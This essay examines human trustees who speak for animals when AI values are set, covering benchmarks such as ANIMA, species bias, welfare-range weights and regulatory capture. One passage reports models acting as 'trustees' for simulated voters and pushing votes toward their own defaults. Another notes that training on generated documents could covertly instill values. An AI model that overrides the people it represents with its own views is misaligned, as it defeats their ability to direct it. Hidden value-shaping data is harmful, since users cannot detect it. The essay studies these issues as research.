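# Human trustees for animals in AI: bias, capture and accountability

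## Why people must speak for animals when an AI's values are set

AI alignment is the effort to give AI systems goals and values that people have good reason to accept. Developers do this mostly by consulting people. They write principles for a model to follow, pay people to compare its answers, and test how it behaves. The result also affects animals, because AI systems already advise people on keeping chickens, spraying crops and planning holidays, and increasingly do these tasks themselves. But no animal can tell a developer what it wants, comment on a draft of the principles or complain about the finished model.

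For animals' interests to shape an AI's values directly, a person has to judge what those interests are and use that judgment to shape the model. This person is a trustee, someone who decides or speaks for others by judging their interests, without instructions from them. The animals are the trustee's principals, meaning those the trustee acts for. Trustee input is anything the trustee supplies that shapes the model, such as a principle, a label, a test question or a vote. Researchers have written little about trustees for animals in AI. Most of the evidence on how such trustees go wrong comes from older bodies that make decisions about animals, such as the committees that review animal experiments, so applying it to AI always requires an inference.

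### Extrapolated volition and the animals it leaves out

One well-known design seems to make trustees unnecessary. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should pursue humanity's extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect, wherever those wishes agree. The AI would model each person's mind in detail, improve the model without changing the person, and act on the wishes common to all the improved models. If people would on reflection want good lives for animals, the AI would provide those lives without anyone having to speak for the animals.

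In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret thinks it is too risky for an AI to extrapolate only human wishes and rely on humans coming to care about animals after ideal reflection. Moret compares this to an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of its company's chief executive, or only those of men. The chief executive might, after ideal reflection, care about everybody equally, but hardly anyone would accept the arrangement, because everyone else's fate would depend on that guess being right. Moret considers the odds worse for animals, because people care most about those who are close and similar to them, and have built factory farming for what Moret calls an almost negligible benefit, the taste of meat.

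Moret proposes instead to extrapolate the volitions of all sentient beings. Any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience would count, including digital minds that do not exist yet. At each moment the AI would act for the beings that exist then, adding new ones as they appear. If it acted for whoever would exist after its next move, it could make its goal easier to meet by mass-producing minds that are easy to please. Yudkowsky has objected that animalsʼ wishes might lead to outcomes people would hate, and that including animals is unfair to the many humans who do not want them included. Moret answers the first objection by pointing out that predators' prey would count too, and the second by asking why unfairness to the powerless matters only when they are human. Even so, Moret does not recommend the plan outright. An AI that valued digital minds but failed to detect their suffering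 could do more damage than one that ignored them, and a campaign for the plan could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

Moret's plan still needs human interpreters. Moret borrows from the researcher Seth Baum a list of choices that designers cannot hand to the AI: standing (whose interests count), measurement (how to identify those interests) and aggregation (how to combine them). The difference between a squirrel and a person matters most for measurement. Moret concedes that nobody has any idea what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would look like. Unlike a person shown a model of her own extrapolated wishes, a squirrel cannot object that the model is wrong, so someone has to decide which of its behaviours reveal what it wants, what "knowing more" would mean for it, and when the model is good enough to act on.

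A hybrid value target is a more modest design that keeps extrapolated human wishes as one part of the AI's goal and adds a separate input for animal welfare. Nobody has to work out what an animal would think if it were enlightened, but people have to estimate how animals fare and decide how much weight that gets against what humans want. This openly gives the trustee more power.

### Trustees and delegates

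The word "trustee" comes from an old argument about parliaments. A delegate carries out the expressed wishes of the people represented, while a trustee follows an independent judgment of their interests, even against their wishes. Edmund Burke, the best-known defender of the trustee's role, warned the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would be no "flatterer". Vink (2019) recounts in *The open society and its animals* that Burke voted against Bristol's explicit wishes on trade with Ireland in 1778, and that by 1780 he had no chance of winning the seat again.

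Bristol's voters could at least remove Edmund Burke from office. According to Vink, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin considers something like that power a condition of formal representation. Those represented need a will of their own, some ability to judge what their representative does, and a way to initiate government action. Without these, the supposed representative is taking care of them, as parents take care of children, rather than representing them.

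Joel Feinberg, a legal philosopher, replied that representation doesn't require a principal who can give directions. Trustees and attorneys commonly act for small children, and for adults with severe mental impairments, who can neither consent to the arrangement nor direct it. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, who wrote about representing future generations, added that the representative must at least be able to make "better than random" judgments about the principal's interests. Feinberg is probably right that this counts as representation. But Pitkin's worry remains, because courts and relatives supervise a child's guardian, and most children grow up and can say how well the guardian did.

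Vink's trustee for animals works from scientific facts, experience and reason, and gives the animals' own preferences a secondary role. A delegate would instead follow the wishes that animals express, which can harm them. Vink gives the example of a national park that has banned dogs because a lethal canine disease has killed several wolves and a couple of pet dogs. Dogs used to a daily walk there still drag their owners toward the entrance, tails wagging. A delegate would campaign to lift the ban, and more dogs would die. Vink contrasts the dogs with people who use tanning salons. A politician may properly defend the sunbathers' choice because they know about skin cancer and have accepted the risk. The dogs don't know about the disease, so they haven't accepted its risk, though their disappointment still counts against the ban.

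This example is easy because the trustee knows about the disease, the dog does not, and the risk of death makes the dog's interest clear. Vink concludes that humans are almost always the better judges of what is good for other animals. That seems right for diseases and traffic, but it is much less obvious for questions about how things feel to the animal. For example, a hen's own choices may be the best evidence of whether open ground is worth a higher risk of foxes to her.

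Giving the job to the AI doesn't help much either. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had language models vote on US policy proposals for 100 invented Americans. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how each outcome would affect the person in the short and the long run. In the simpler of two versions, the trustee's vote went to the option with the higher weighted average of the two estimates. On questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes toward the experts. On contested questions, it moved them toward the model's default, the position it took when it had no voter to consider. GPT-4o's agreement with its own default rose from 63% to 83%, and average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. These are older models, and the voters were human.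 If the pattern carries over to animals, a model that judges what hens need will mostly repeat human assumptions from its training wherever the science is unsettled.

### Where a trustee's judgment enters an AI

Written principles are the most visible place to include animals in an AI's values. In constitutional training, a model checks its own answers against a list of principles and revises the answers, until the principles shape its ordinary behaviour. In late 2023, an animal advocate noted in *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI* that neither OpenAI's charter nor the constitution Anthropic had written for its model Claude mentioned animals. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution does, referring to the "welfare of animals and all sentient beings", according to Animal Ethics' *Why current language models should align* (2026). Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group that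 wants AI to show more concern for animals, says in Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* that this constitution contains an explicit instruction about not harming non-human animals.

Regulators can write principles too. CaML reports in the same article that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists "risk to non-human welfare" as a systemic risk for model providers to consider. Neither that phrase nor Anthropic's specifies a species or a way to measure welfare, so much depends on who applies them.

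In the next stage, people usually label which of two answers they prefer, and the model learns to produce that kind. *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI* suggested that companies tell these labellers to pick the answer least harmful to animals. No company is publicly known to have done so, and the nearest documented case involves training text instead. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on roughly 3,000 documents that another AI had generated from their template. The documents portrayed organisations that attend to welfare as more efficient and innovative, but contained no instruction to care about animals. They also credited research findings to institutions that the software picked at random from a list of 50. On the researchers' own test of reasoning about animals, the model scored 77%, against 40% for one trained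 on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage had vanished after 5,000 examples of ordinary training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that the same technique could instill bad values, and they ask for audits of training data and wider participation in choosing which values go in. Such safeguards are needed because a user of their finished model would have no way of knowing that the documents existed.

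Species weights guide an AI's choice when helping one animal would harm another. A trustee might supply welfare ranges, which are estimates of how good or bad a species' experiences can be relative to a human's, and the AI could use them to compare a harm to hens with a harm to shrimp. There is no public example of a developer using welfare ranges this way in a deployed model. The weights stay implicit in the behavior that the principles, labels and tests happen to reward.

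A trustee with a seat on an oversight body could still act after an AI's values are set. *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI* proposed representatives for animals on the American and British government bodies for AI safety and on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. It cited a precedent from outside AI, the German government's creation of an animal welfare office with a permanent post for representing animals' interests. No AI oversight body is known to have an equivalent post.

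That leaves tests, where trustees have done the most.

### AnimalHarmBench

Two tests have been called AnimalHarmBench. A team led by Arturs Kaņepājs presented the first in 2025, and it scored how far a model's answers raised the risk of harm to animals. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* reports that a second group of builders found this test slow and its questions repetitive. They also objected that it marked down answers that might help someone break the law, including to rescue animals, but treated lawful intensive farming as neutral, so a model could score well by refusing to engage. Sentient Futures presented version 2.0 as an update, but the technical documentation, Inspect Evals' *ANIMA*, now describes it as a separate test with different questions, scoring and authors. The builders renamed it ANIMA, for Animal Norms In Moral Assessment, in May 2026 because the two tests' names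 clashed.

CaML and Sentient Futures, an organisation that works on AI and non-human welfare, wrote the questions, and Moret was among the outside collaborators. The version in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's paper has 26 questions, on subjects such as farming, wildlife management, research ethics, city planning and invented species. The current set has 115, and most of the additions are in languages other than English. Up to 13 criteria apply to each answer, including whether it considers the interests of animals that might be sentient, gives priority to severe harms and large numbers, and admits uncertainty. A second language model acts as judge and marks each applicable criterion pass or fail, and the average gives a score between 0 and 1. The judge in the paper was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; CaML's *Open Welfare Alignment Evals for Frontier Models* adds OpenAI's GPT-5-nano for the public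 leaderboard. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the judge's marks against those of human experts.

One disputed mark shows how much a score depends on the criteria. Asked whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the boar because it plays a part in an ecosystem and farmers can breed more pigs. The judge failed this answer for prejudice, because the full criterion lists wildness and customary human uses among the superficial properties that should not lower an animal's claim to care. Gemini passed with an answer that left the choice to the user's ethical framework. One reader objected that species often does correlate with morally relevant differences, as between an octopus and a shrimp. A builder defended the mark and said that many AIs rank dogs above pigs for no good reason. The criterion is in effect a species weight, because someone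 decided that wildness should count for nothing, and a conservation biologist might well have decided otherwise.

In the first published results GPT-4.1 scored 0.72, Grok 4 Fast 0.704 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.650. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.555 to 0.723, the top score, after CaML trained it on its own documents, so the same group had a hand in both the exam and the winning candidate. Inspect Evals gives a fuller breakdown for four models on an earlier revision of the questions:

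| Criterion | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.782 | 0.680 | 0.644 | 0.639 |
| Considers animals' interests | 0.510 | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.391 |
| Avoids prejudice between species | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Cites evidence about sentience | 0.338 | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.195 |
| Takes precautions with unfamiliar beings | 0.475 | 0.412 | 0.250 | 0.273 |

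Higher scores are better. The documentation defines 1 as a fail, whereas the paper defines it as a pass, but the figures only make sense under the paper's definition, because all four models score close to 1 on control questions about things with no plausible claim to sentience. The latest ranking that CaML describes for Faunalytics dates from before the May 2026 renaming, so it leaves out the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 came first and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, came last. CaML attributes the difference to the new wording in Anthropic's constitution, which is a reasonable guess, though successive models also differ in many other ways.

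In *An Empirical Review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* (2026), an independent tester told Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to play a strict follower of Descartes, who regarded animals as machines, and then an opponent of all discrimination by species. The benchmark ranked the versions correctly and detected a slight shift that the tester had trained in. But the scores ranged only from about 0.56 to 0.84, and the unmodified model got 0.79 even though it often treated animal use as normal without question. By itself, a score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of how safe a model is for animals.

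Good answers also do not guarantee good conduct. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) introduced a test, known as TAC, in which models book trips for customers who have not mentioned animals. The July 2026 write-up, *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, reports that none of ten leading models avoided the harmful bookings more often than the 65% expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.6 led CaML's ranking of answers and has a line about animals in its constitution, but in an earlier run, covered in Inspect Evals' *TAC Evaluation Report*, it chose the kinder option only 32% of the time. That rose to 79% when its instructions mentioned welfare.

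### Who does the job now, and how they can fail

Most of today's trustees took on the role without being chosen by anyone with authority over the matter. Anthropic's staff wrote the phrase about animals because Anthropic employs them to write its constitution. CaML and Sentient Futures took up testing on their own initiative. CaML is funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and private donors, and its stated aims include putting pressure on AI companies. The UK government's AI safety institute hosts their test, which gives it standing but doesn't make them answerable to anyone. AI models now do some of the work too. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) describes another test, SpeciesismBench, whose 1,003 statements were all written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet from examples the researchers supplied.

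The law can provide better representation than this, as it has for the Whanganui River in New Zealand. Morris and Peng, in *Beyond Human Values*, describe the Te Awa Tupua Act of 2017, which made the river a legal person and gave two representatives a statutory duty to speak for it. That year an Indian high court also declared the Ganges and Yamuna persons, but it named as their guardians serving officials from the administration that had failed for decades to control their pollution. India's Supreme Court suspended the order four months later.

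A trustee can fail animals in four ways. The first is honest error, a good-faith mistake about the animals or how to help them. Vink calls this misuse of power, as distinct from abuse. Better information was enough to correct one such error in ANIMA, whose builders replaced five questions after learning that they looked too much like test questions.

Bias is consistent error in one direction, usually in favor of some species, whether or not anyone benefits. Language models can be biased in this way too. Nautilus' *AI's Innate Bias Against Animals* (2025) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 rarely identified an animal welfare problem in a poisoned farm unless the animals were dogs or cats. More information may not correct bias, because bias affects which information people collect.

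Capture occurs when a body's decisions steadily shift in favor of an interest it was meant to judge or check. India's river guardians were exposed to it from the first day because their employer was the party they would have had to challenge. The remedy has to apply to whoever appoints and pays the trustee.

A trustee has unchecked discretion when no one can contest their decisions. This is a fault in the trustee's position, even if the decisions are good. Morris and Peng make this complaint about Anthropic's constitution, which the company writes and enforces alone, and Vink thinks animals are especially vulnerable to abuse of such power.

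An outsider who sees only the result will often struggle to tell these failures apart. If the failing mark for saving the boar was wrong, the builders may have misjudged how much ecology matters to animals, favored farmed animals out of habit, or written the criterion to suit a campaign. To find out which, someone would need to know who drafted the criterion, what evidence they used and who funded the work, and have the standing to ask.

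## Bias toward familiar and appealing species

Suppose a panel spends an afternoon writing test questions about food for an AI. The members think of pigs and hens before shrimp, feel more for pigs than for shrimp, and find much more research on pigs. They end up with several questions about pigs and none about shrimp, though each choice seemed reasonable at the time.

The bias is stronger for charismatic species, such as sea turtles and dogs, than for pigs, which aren't especially popular. Charismatic species attract more human sympathy or attention than their interests or numbers explain. A trustee can favor them when thinking of examples, deciding what to care about, gathering evidence and choosing what goes into the principles or the test. An animal left out at an early step isn't considered at the later ones, so a mild preference at the start can exclude it completely.

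### Which animals come to mind

Even people who set out to measure bias between species can favor familiar or appealing animals. SpeciesismBench, the test in *Speciesism in AI*, roughly matches its mix of statements to how common each use of animals is, so 536 of the 1,003 statements concern meat. The mix does not reflect the number of animals involved. Only 51 statements are about animals listed as fish, compared with 46 about pigs and 46 about rabbits, although the paper's figures show that people kill over 100 billion farmed fish a year and more than 70 billion other farmed animals. A model could treat fish as objects and lose only about 5% of the marks.

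Some people defend starting with familiar animals. Pablo Magaña Fernández, a philosopher at Trinity College Dublin, wants animals to have political representation. In The Irish Times' *Some people believe animals should have political representation. But which animals?*, he suggests beginning with "higher mammals", whose moral status people largely agree on, and deciding about ants, spiders and lobsters when there is better evidence. He thinks a proposal to represent animals that citizens don't care about would fail. That is a good argument for parliaments, which need public support, but a weaker one for AI, because a developer can add a question about lobsters without winning a vote.

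An early list of animals may also be hard to correct later. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, a post from the animal advocacy group Anima International, suggests training models on practical decisions that people feel sure about, such as paying somewhat more for higher-welfare meat and eggs. The model would work out a general rule from many such cases. But people feel surest about the animals they know, so the model would probably learn its rule from pigs and hens and then have to apply it to shrimps. Anima International doesn't know whether this training would carry over to harder questions.

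### Sympathy and evolutionary distance

People generally feel less for an animal the more distantly it is related to them. *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019) reports an online survey in which 3,500 people compared photographs of 52 species, including plants and fungi. Each person saw 22 pairs. Some were asked whose feelings they could understand better, and others whose life they would save first. A species' score was the probability that people chose it over a random alternative.

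Scores for empathy ran from 0.12 to 0.91 and those for compassion from 0.08 to 0.79. Both fell steadily with the time since the species' ancestors split from ours, and levelled off at roughly 600 million years. Scores did not drop suddenly between vertebrates and invertebrates, the boundary used in many animal welfare laws.

The great white shark and the oak got more compassion than their distance from humans would predict. The tick got much less than all the other low-scoring species, including plants. A tick has a nervous system, and there is no good evidence that an oak can suffer, so people weren't choosing whom to save by judging which organism could feel more.

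People can often distinguish between liking an animal and thinking that it matters. Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, told some Americans to rely on emotion and others to rely on reason, then had 508 of them divide $100 between two charities. When the choice was between dogs and pigs, the emotion group gave dogs $74 on average and the reason group gave them $63. Participants said they liked dogs much more than pigs but thought dogs deserved only slightly more moral status. In a further experiment, participants gave dogs no higher moral status than chimpanzees, elephants or pigs.

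So asking trustees to give reasons should reduce favoritism between animals, though in this experiment it removed less than half of the dogs' advantage. But when the choice was between humans and animals, the reasoning group gave humans $73 and the emotional group gave them $55. A panel that deliberates carefully may therefore treat pigs and dogs more equally while giving both less weight relative to people. Caviola and Capraro note that participants may simply have answered the way they thought a rational or an emotional person would.

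Reasoning about mental abilities doesn't remove the preference for humans either. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 Americans whether a mentally impaired human or a chimpanzee should get a life-saving medicine. They described both as equally able to suffer, and in some cases said the chimpanzee had the greater mental capacity. Even then, 66% chose the human and 14% the chimpanzee. Participants also cared more about mental capacity in animals than in humans. When choosing between two chimpanzees, 48% favored the more capable one, compared with only 32% when choosing between two humans. If trustees have a similar habit when comparing animals, they will demand proof of a shrimp's mental abilities without having demanded the same for a dog.

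### Where conservation money goes

Such preferences affect how conservation money is spent. The largest recent study is *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guenard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025). It covers 14,566 projects from 1992 to 2016, worth $1.963 billion, according to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*. Vertebrates received 82.9% of the money, while plants and invertebrates received 6.6% each. Birds and mammals received 85% of the vertebrate funding.

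Funding is even more uneven within a single group. *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (University of Hong Kong, 2025) reports that seven species of marine turtle received 87% of the money for reptiles, although more than a thousand species of lizards and snakes are threatened. Nearly a third of all the funding went to species that are not threatened, and almost 94% of threatened species received nothing.

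These percentages can't be applied directly to animal welfare, because conservation values species and welfare concerns individuals. A fungus can go extinct but, as far as anyone knows, cannot suffer, so a trustee for animals need not object if fungi get little money. Conservationists value the last fifty frogs of a rare species above fifty common frogs, while a welfare trustee would count them equally if they have the same capacity to feel. The percentages are still relevant because they show that funders departed from their own field's standard. Funders had a public list of threatened species and spent much of their money elsewhere. Large animals can cost more to protect, which may explain some of this, but it is hard to explain the turtles' share that way.

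An official ranking doesn't necessarily correct this bias. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* cites research by Bellon which found that, under the US Endangered Species Act, a species' popularity on the internet affected federal agencies' spending on it more than the government's own priority ranking did. An AI developer could have the same problem if it adopted a fair list of species but let staff choose which test failures to fix first.

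### How language models treat different species

*Speciesism in AI* tested 17 models from 2025 or earlier on its benchmark, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3. The benchmark's statements were remarks by a user, such as one praising a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist, or discriminating by species, but judged only 34% morally wrong.

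The 34% is weak evidence of bias, because people disagree about whether leather jackets are wrong and the benchmark gives credit only for condemning them. The differences between animals are stronger evidence, since the models condemned 69% of the statements about rabbits and 27% of those about sheep. But the models also condemned the use of animals for fur (49%) more often than for meat (28%), so part of the gap may reflect which uses the statements described for each animal.

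In a separate experiment, researchers asked four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2024, to continue a sentence about killing, processing or eating an animal, and changed only the animal. On average, the models went along with it 59% of the time when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but objected 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. They made excuses for the violence in 19% of the answers about farmed animals and 0.6% of the others. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to 71% of the prompts about farmed animals, so a model trained on human text need not follow the usual pattern.

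The models' answers about humans and animals were less consistent. Seven models answered a dilemma from Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in which two boats are sinking and only one can be saved. They nearly always saved one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than either adults or children had shown. But they showed no preference between a human and a chimpanzee with the same mental capacity, and five of the seven chose the chimpanzee when it was the more capable. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models' answers depend on cognitive ability rather than species. That would still be bad for shrimps, since cognitive ability is not the same as the ability to suffer. The dilemmas all come from published studies, so they may also have been in the models' training data.

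Newer models in the study were not reliably better. Claude Sonnet 3.5 condemned 30% of the statements, version 3.7 condemned 19% and version 4 condemned 21%. All the models tested are now old, and current ones may behave differently. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) found that three small models rated animals' minds at 4.0 out of 10 on average, while people rated them at 6.3. A trustee who has an AI draft principles or test questions should therefore check which animals the draft leaves out.

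### A thousand pigs or a hundred thousand shrimps

One way to counter these habits is to compare species numerically. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* gives welfare ranges for 11 farmed species. The research group reviewed the literature for traits that might be linked to intense feelings, combined several ways of scoring them, and adjusted the results for the chance that the animal isn't sentient. A pig's median welfare range is 0.515, with a 90% range from 0.005 to 1.031. A shrimp's median is 0.031, with a 90% range from 0 to 1.149.

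Suppose an AI is advising a food company that can spare either 1,000 pigs or 100,000 shrimps from a harm. Assume the harm lasts equally long for both and takes up the same share of each animal's welfare range. The AI can then multiply the number of animals by the welfare range:

| Welfare ranges used | 1,000 pigs | 100,000 shrimps |
|---|---|---|
| Medians for both | 515 | 3,100 |
| High for pigs, median for shrimps | 1,031 | 3,100 |
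| Median for pigs, low for shrimps | 515 | 0 |
| Low for pigs, high for shrimps | 5 | 114,900 |
| Means for both | 484 | 19,000 |

At the median estimates, the shrimps count six times as much as the pigs. The order reverses if a shrimp's welfare range is below about 0.005, which is well within the estimate's uncertainty. At the means, the shrimps count 39 times as much, because a small chance that shrimps feel very intensely raises the mean far more than the median. The means come from *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a set of technical tables whose medians differ slightly from those used here.

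A trustee can therefore change the answer without expressing any opinion about shrimps. Someone who prefers pigs can stress the low estimate, someone campaigning for shrimps can use the mean, and both can cite the same respected source. To prevent this, a panel should choose its rule for handling uncertainty before it knows which animals the rule will help.

The calculation also assumes that only pleasure and pain matter, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that dropping the first assumption would probably change the gap between humans and other animals by less than a factor of ten. That is modest given how uncertain the numbers are, but if a change that size affected only the shrimps, it could erase their lead when the median estimates are used. Rethink Priorities calls its estimates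 "placeholders".

Anima International doubts that current training can give a model precise weights for competing principles. A developer might do better to have the model consult a published table of weights, so that outsiders could at least see the numbers it used.

### Telling evidence apart from bias

A trustee could partly justify giving pigs more attention by pointing to the stronger evidence that they can feel. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the chance of sentience below 30% for pigs, chickens, carp or salmon, or below 1% for the invertebrates it studied. Doubts about sentience can greatly lower the final numbers even without any dislike of the species. In the technical tables, allowing for the possibility that crabs aren't sentient reduces their median range about twelvefold, from 0.308 to 0.026.

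But the evidence depends partly on which animals people like. Inside Climate News' *‘Beauty Bias’ for Wildlife Among the Public and Researchers Could Jeopardize Conservation* describes a study that found bird researchers spent most of their time and resources on attractive, conveniently located species. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, the review of more than 90 traits behind the estimates, found less information on most invertebrates than on land vertebrates. When it found no evidence that an animal had a trait, this was usually because nobody had looked, and rarely because there was evidence that the animal lacked it.

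Rethink Priorities chose to count missing data against the animal, which is cautious in one sense but penalises species that researchers have neglected. It suspects that a lack of research largely explains why carp and salmon score lower than pigs and chickens. If a panel gave fish less attention because of their low scores, it would be using past neglect to justify further neglect.

The easiest way to separate bias from evidence is to compare animals for which the evidence is similar. Caviola and Capraro report that people think dogs and pigs have roughly equal mental capacities. If a trustee protects dogs from treatment that it accepts for pigs, the reason is unlikely to be better evidence that dogs are sentient.

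Where the evidence differs between species, the trustee needs to judge it by the same standard. Rethink Priorities' reviewers first concluded that honey bees probably could do transitive inference (working out that A beats C from knowing that A beats B and B beats C) and that pigs probably couldn't. When they checked, they found that researchers had held the two animals to different standards, and they changed the answer for pigs. People who had not worked on the original reviews then rechecked 15% of the traits for each species. They changed a few unknowns to a weak yes, but never changed a yes to a no or a no to a yes.

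The next step is to compare the discount the evidence supports with the one the animal gets. Doubt about sentience might justify giving a crab a twelfth of the weight it would otherwise have, but because people farm so many crustaceans, that doubt alone can't justify a test with no questions about them. The trustee may have another reason, such as not knowing how to help them, but should have to state it.

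Panel members could also read a summary of the evidence about an unnamed species and set a weight before learning what the animal was. If they then learned it was a shrimp and wanted to lower the weight, they would have to point to something missing from the summary. This method is untested on trustees, and experts might guess the species, but it would be easy to try.

Bees scored higher than salmon in Rethink Priorities' estimates, at 0.071 against 0.056. The researchers found this implausible, but they also worried about their own bias toward vertebrates and had no principled way to adjust the scores, so they left them unchanged. A trustee should also be willing to accept odd results when following the evidence, provided that the uncertainty stays visible.

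### Seats, agenda time and conflicts between species

Adding more people to a panel won't help much if they all prefer the same animals, so a remedy has to change what they consider. Education may help a little. Ragusa (2025) writes in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* that people often feel more compassion after learning about the intelligence of octopuses or the way fish care for their young. Publishing the weight given to each species is more reliable, because others can then check it. As Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* points out, people who avoid explicit comparisons between species still make them, but without examining them.

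A stronger measure would reserve seats for groups of animals. Magaña Fernández mentions proposals to reserve seats in parliament for representatives of animals in general. An AI panel could go further, with separate seats for mammals, birds, fish, crustaceans and insects, so that someone is always responsible for animals that are easily overlooked, such as shrimps.

It is hard to decide how many votes each group should get. One seat per group would ignore the huge differences in numbers. Seats in proportion to numbers would let trustees for fish and invertebrates outvote all the others, even if many of these animals feel little or nothing. If the numbers were weighted by welfare range, shrimps could dominate the panel or have no seat at all, depending on whether the panel used the high or low end of the estimate. How the groups are divided also matters, because a single seat for invertebrates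 would combine octopuses, with a median welfare range of 0.213, and silkworms, with 0.002.

Fixed agenda time avoids most of this, because it guarantees that each group is discussed without deciding its voting power. Before approving a set of principles or a test, the panel would discuss every major group of animals that the AI's decisions could affect. It would record how many animals are at stake, what is known about their capacity to suffer, and why any group was left without a principle or test question. Panel members might still not care about shrimps, but they would have to explain leaving them out, and others could criticise that decision.

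Neither device settles conflicts between species. Magaña Fernández asks whether predators and prey should get "two voices", and replies that representation doesn't resolve such disputes even among humans, who still have to deliberate and negotiate. These conflicts also arise in ordinary advice. An AI that tells people to replace beef with chicken spares some cattle, but farmers must raise many more chickens because each bird yields so little meat. A member who spoke only for mammals would welcome that advice, while one who spoke only for birds would oppose it. Their votes would depend more on how the panel had divided its seats than on which diet causes less suffering.

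A better arrangement would make every member responsible for all the animals and give each one a group to study and report on. The member assigned to fish would have to make sure the panel understood the situation of fish, but would not have to side with them against chickens. That member might be hard to find, since fewer people have studied fish welfare than mammal welfare, and some of those who know farmed fish best may earn their living from fish farming.

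## Capture by farming interests

A person who earns a living from fish farming can still judge farmed fish fairly, and may know things about them that nobody else does. But when the people who supply a panel's members, evidence and future jobs all profit from the same answers, the panel's decisions may drift toward those answers over several years, even if every member is honest. Economists and political scientists have studied this kind of capture in the regulators of railways, airlines and banks, and legal scholars have since applied the theory to farm animals.

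### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, and that it mostly works for their benefit. One example was the US limit on oil imports, which by Stigler's figures cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. Stigler thought voters would have rejected the limit in a direct and informed vote. But $25 is too little to make most people study oil policy or campaign against it, while each oil company stood to gain a great deal. A politician who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten determined efforts to elect someone else, and could not win enough votes to stay in office from people whom each favour would only have mildly annoyed.

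Industries find it harder to win favourable regulation when the people it would hurt can organise. Stigler looked at when US states began licensing various occupations, which limits competition and tends to raise prices. Most customers of licensed trades are scattered members of the public, but vets' customers were livestock farmers. States with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later. Stigler admitted that his data were crude, but this pattern fits the idea that organised customers can delay a measure that hurts them.

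Animals are an extreme case because they lose a lot and cannot organise at all. By Stigler's reasoning, a loss as large as a caged hen's should motivate a group to lobby hard, but hens can't vote, donate or find out that someone is drafting a standard for cages. Only people can object for them, and most people, like the oil consumer, care somewhat and know little. Animal charities partly make up for this, but they depend on donors with many other causes to choose from.

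### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too easily. They want an accuser to give an account of the public interest that evidence could disprove, then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's. The accuser must also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Applying this test to a trustee for animals means replacing the public interest with the animals' interests. That makes the test harder for an accuser to meet, since people disagree about what hens need.

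A much-quoted letter shows how demanding the test is. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the commission that supervised railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that it would increasingly take the railways' view as it aged. Scholars have cited the letter as evidence that the railways had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter is only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter.

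They accept that their test will miss some real cases. The test suits a historian who wants to establish what happened, but anyone designing a panel can reasonably act on weaker evidence. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company should step aside from its case, even without proof that the ruling would have been biased.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where regulation is still better than none, from strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping or completely replacing it. A weakly captured animal panel would still be worth having, but a strongly captured one could do harm, because a company could point to its approval while the animals fared no better, much as Olney hoped to use the commission.

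In capture through money or jobs, an official softens a rule because of a reward, such as a campaign donation to a political ally or the prospect of a well-paid post. Capture through a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, needs no reward. Officials deal with an industry so often that they begin to think like the people in it, and may not notice. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard of proof to both kinds of capture, so an accuser must show that firms set out to shape how officials think. Cultural capture is harder to prevent, because a disclosure form can reveal a payment but not that a panel member has absorbed the industry's way of thinking.

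### Who chooses the members and the agenda

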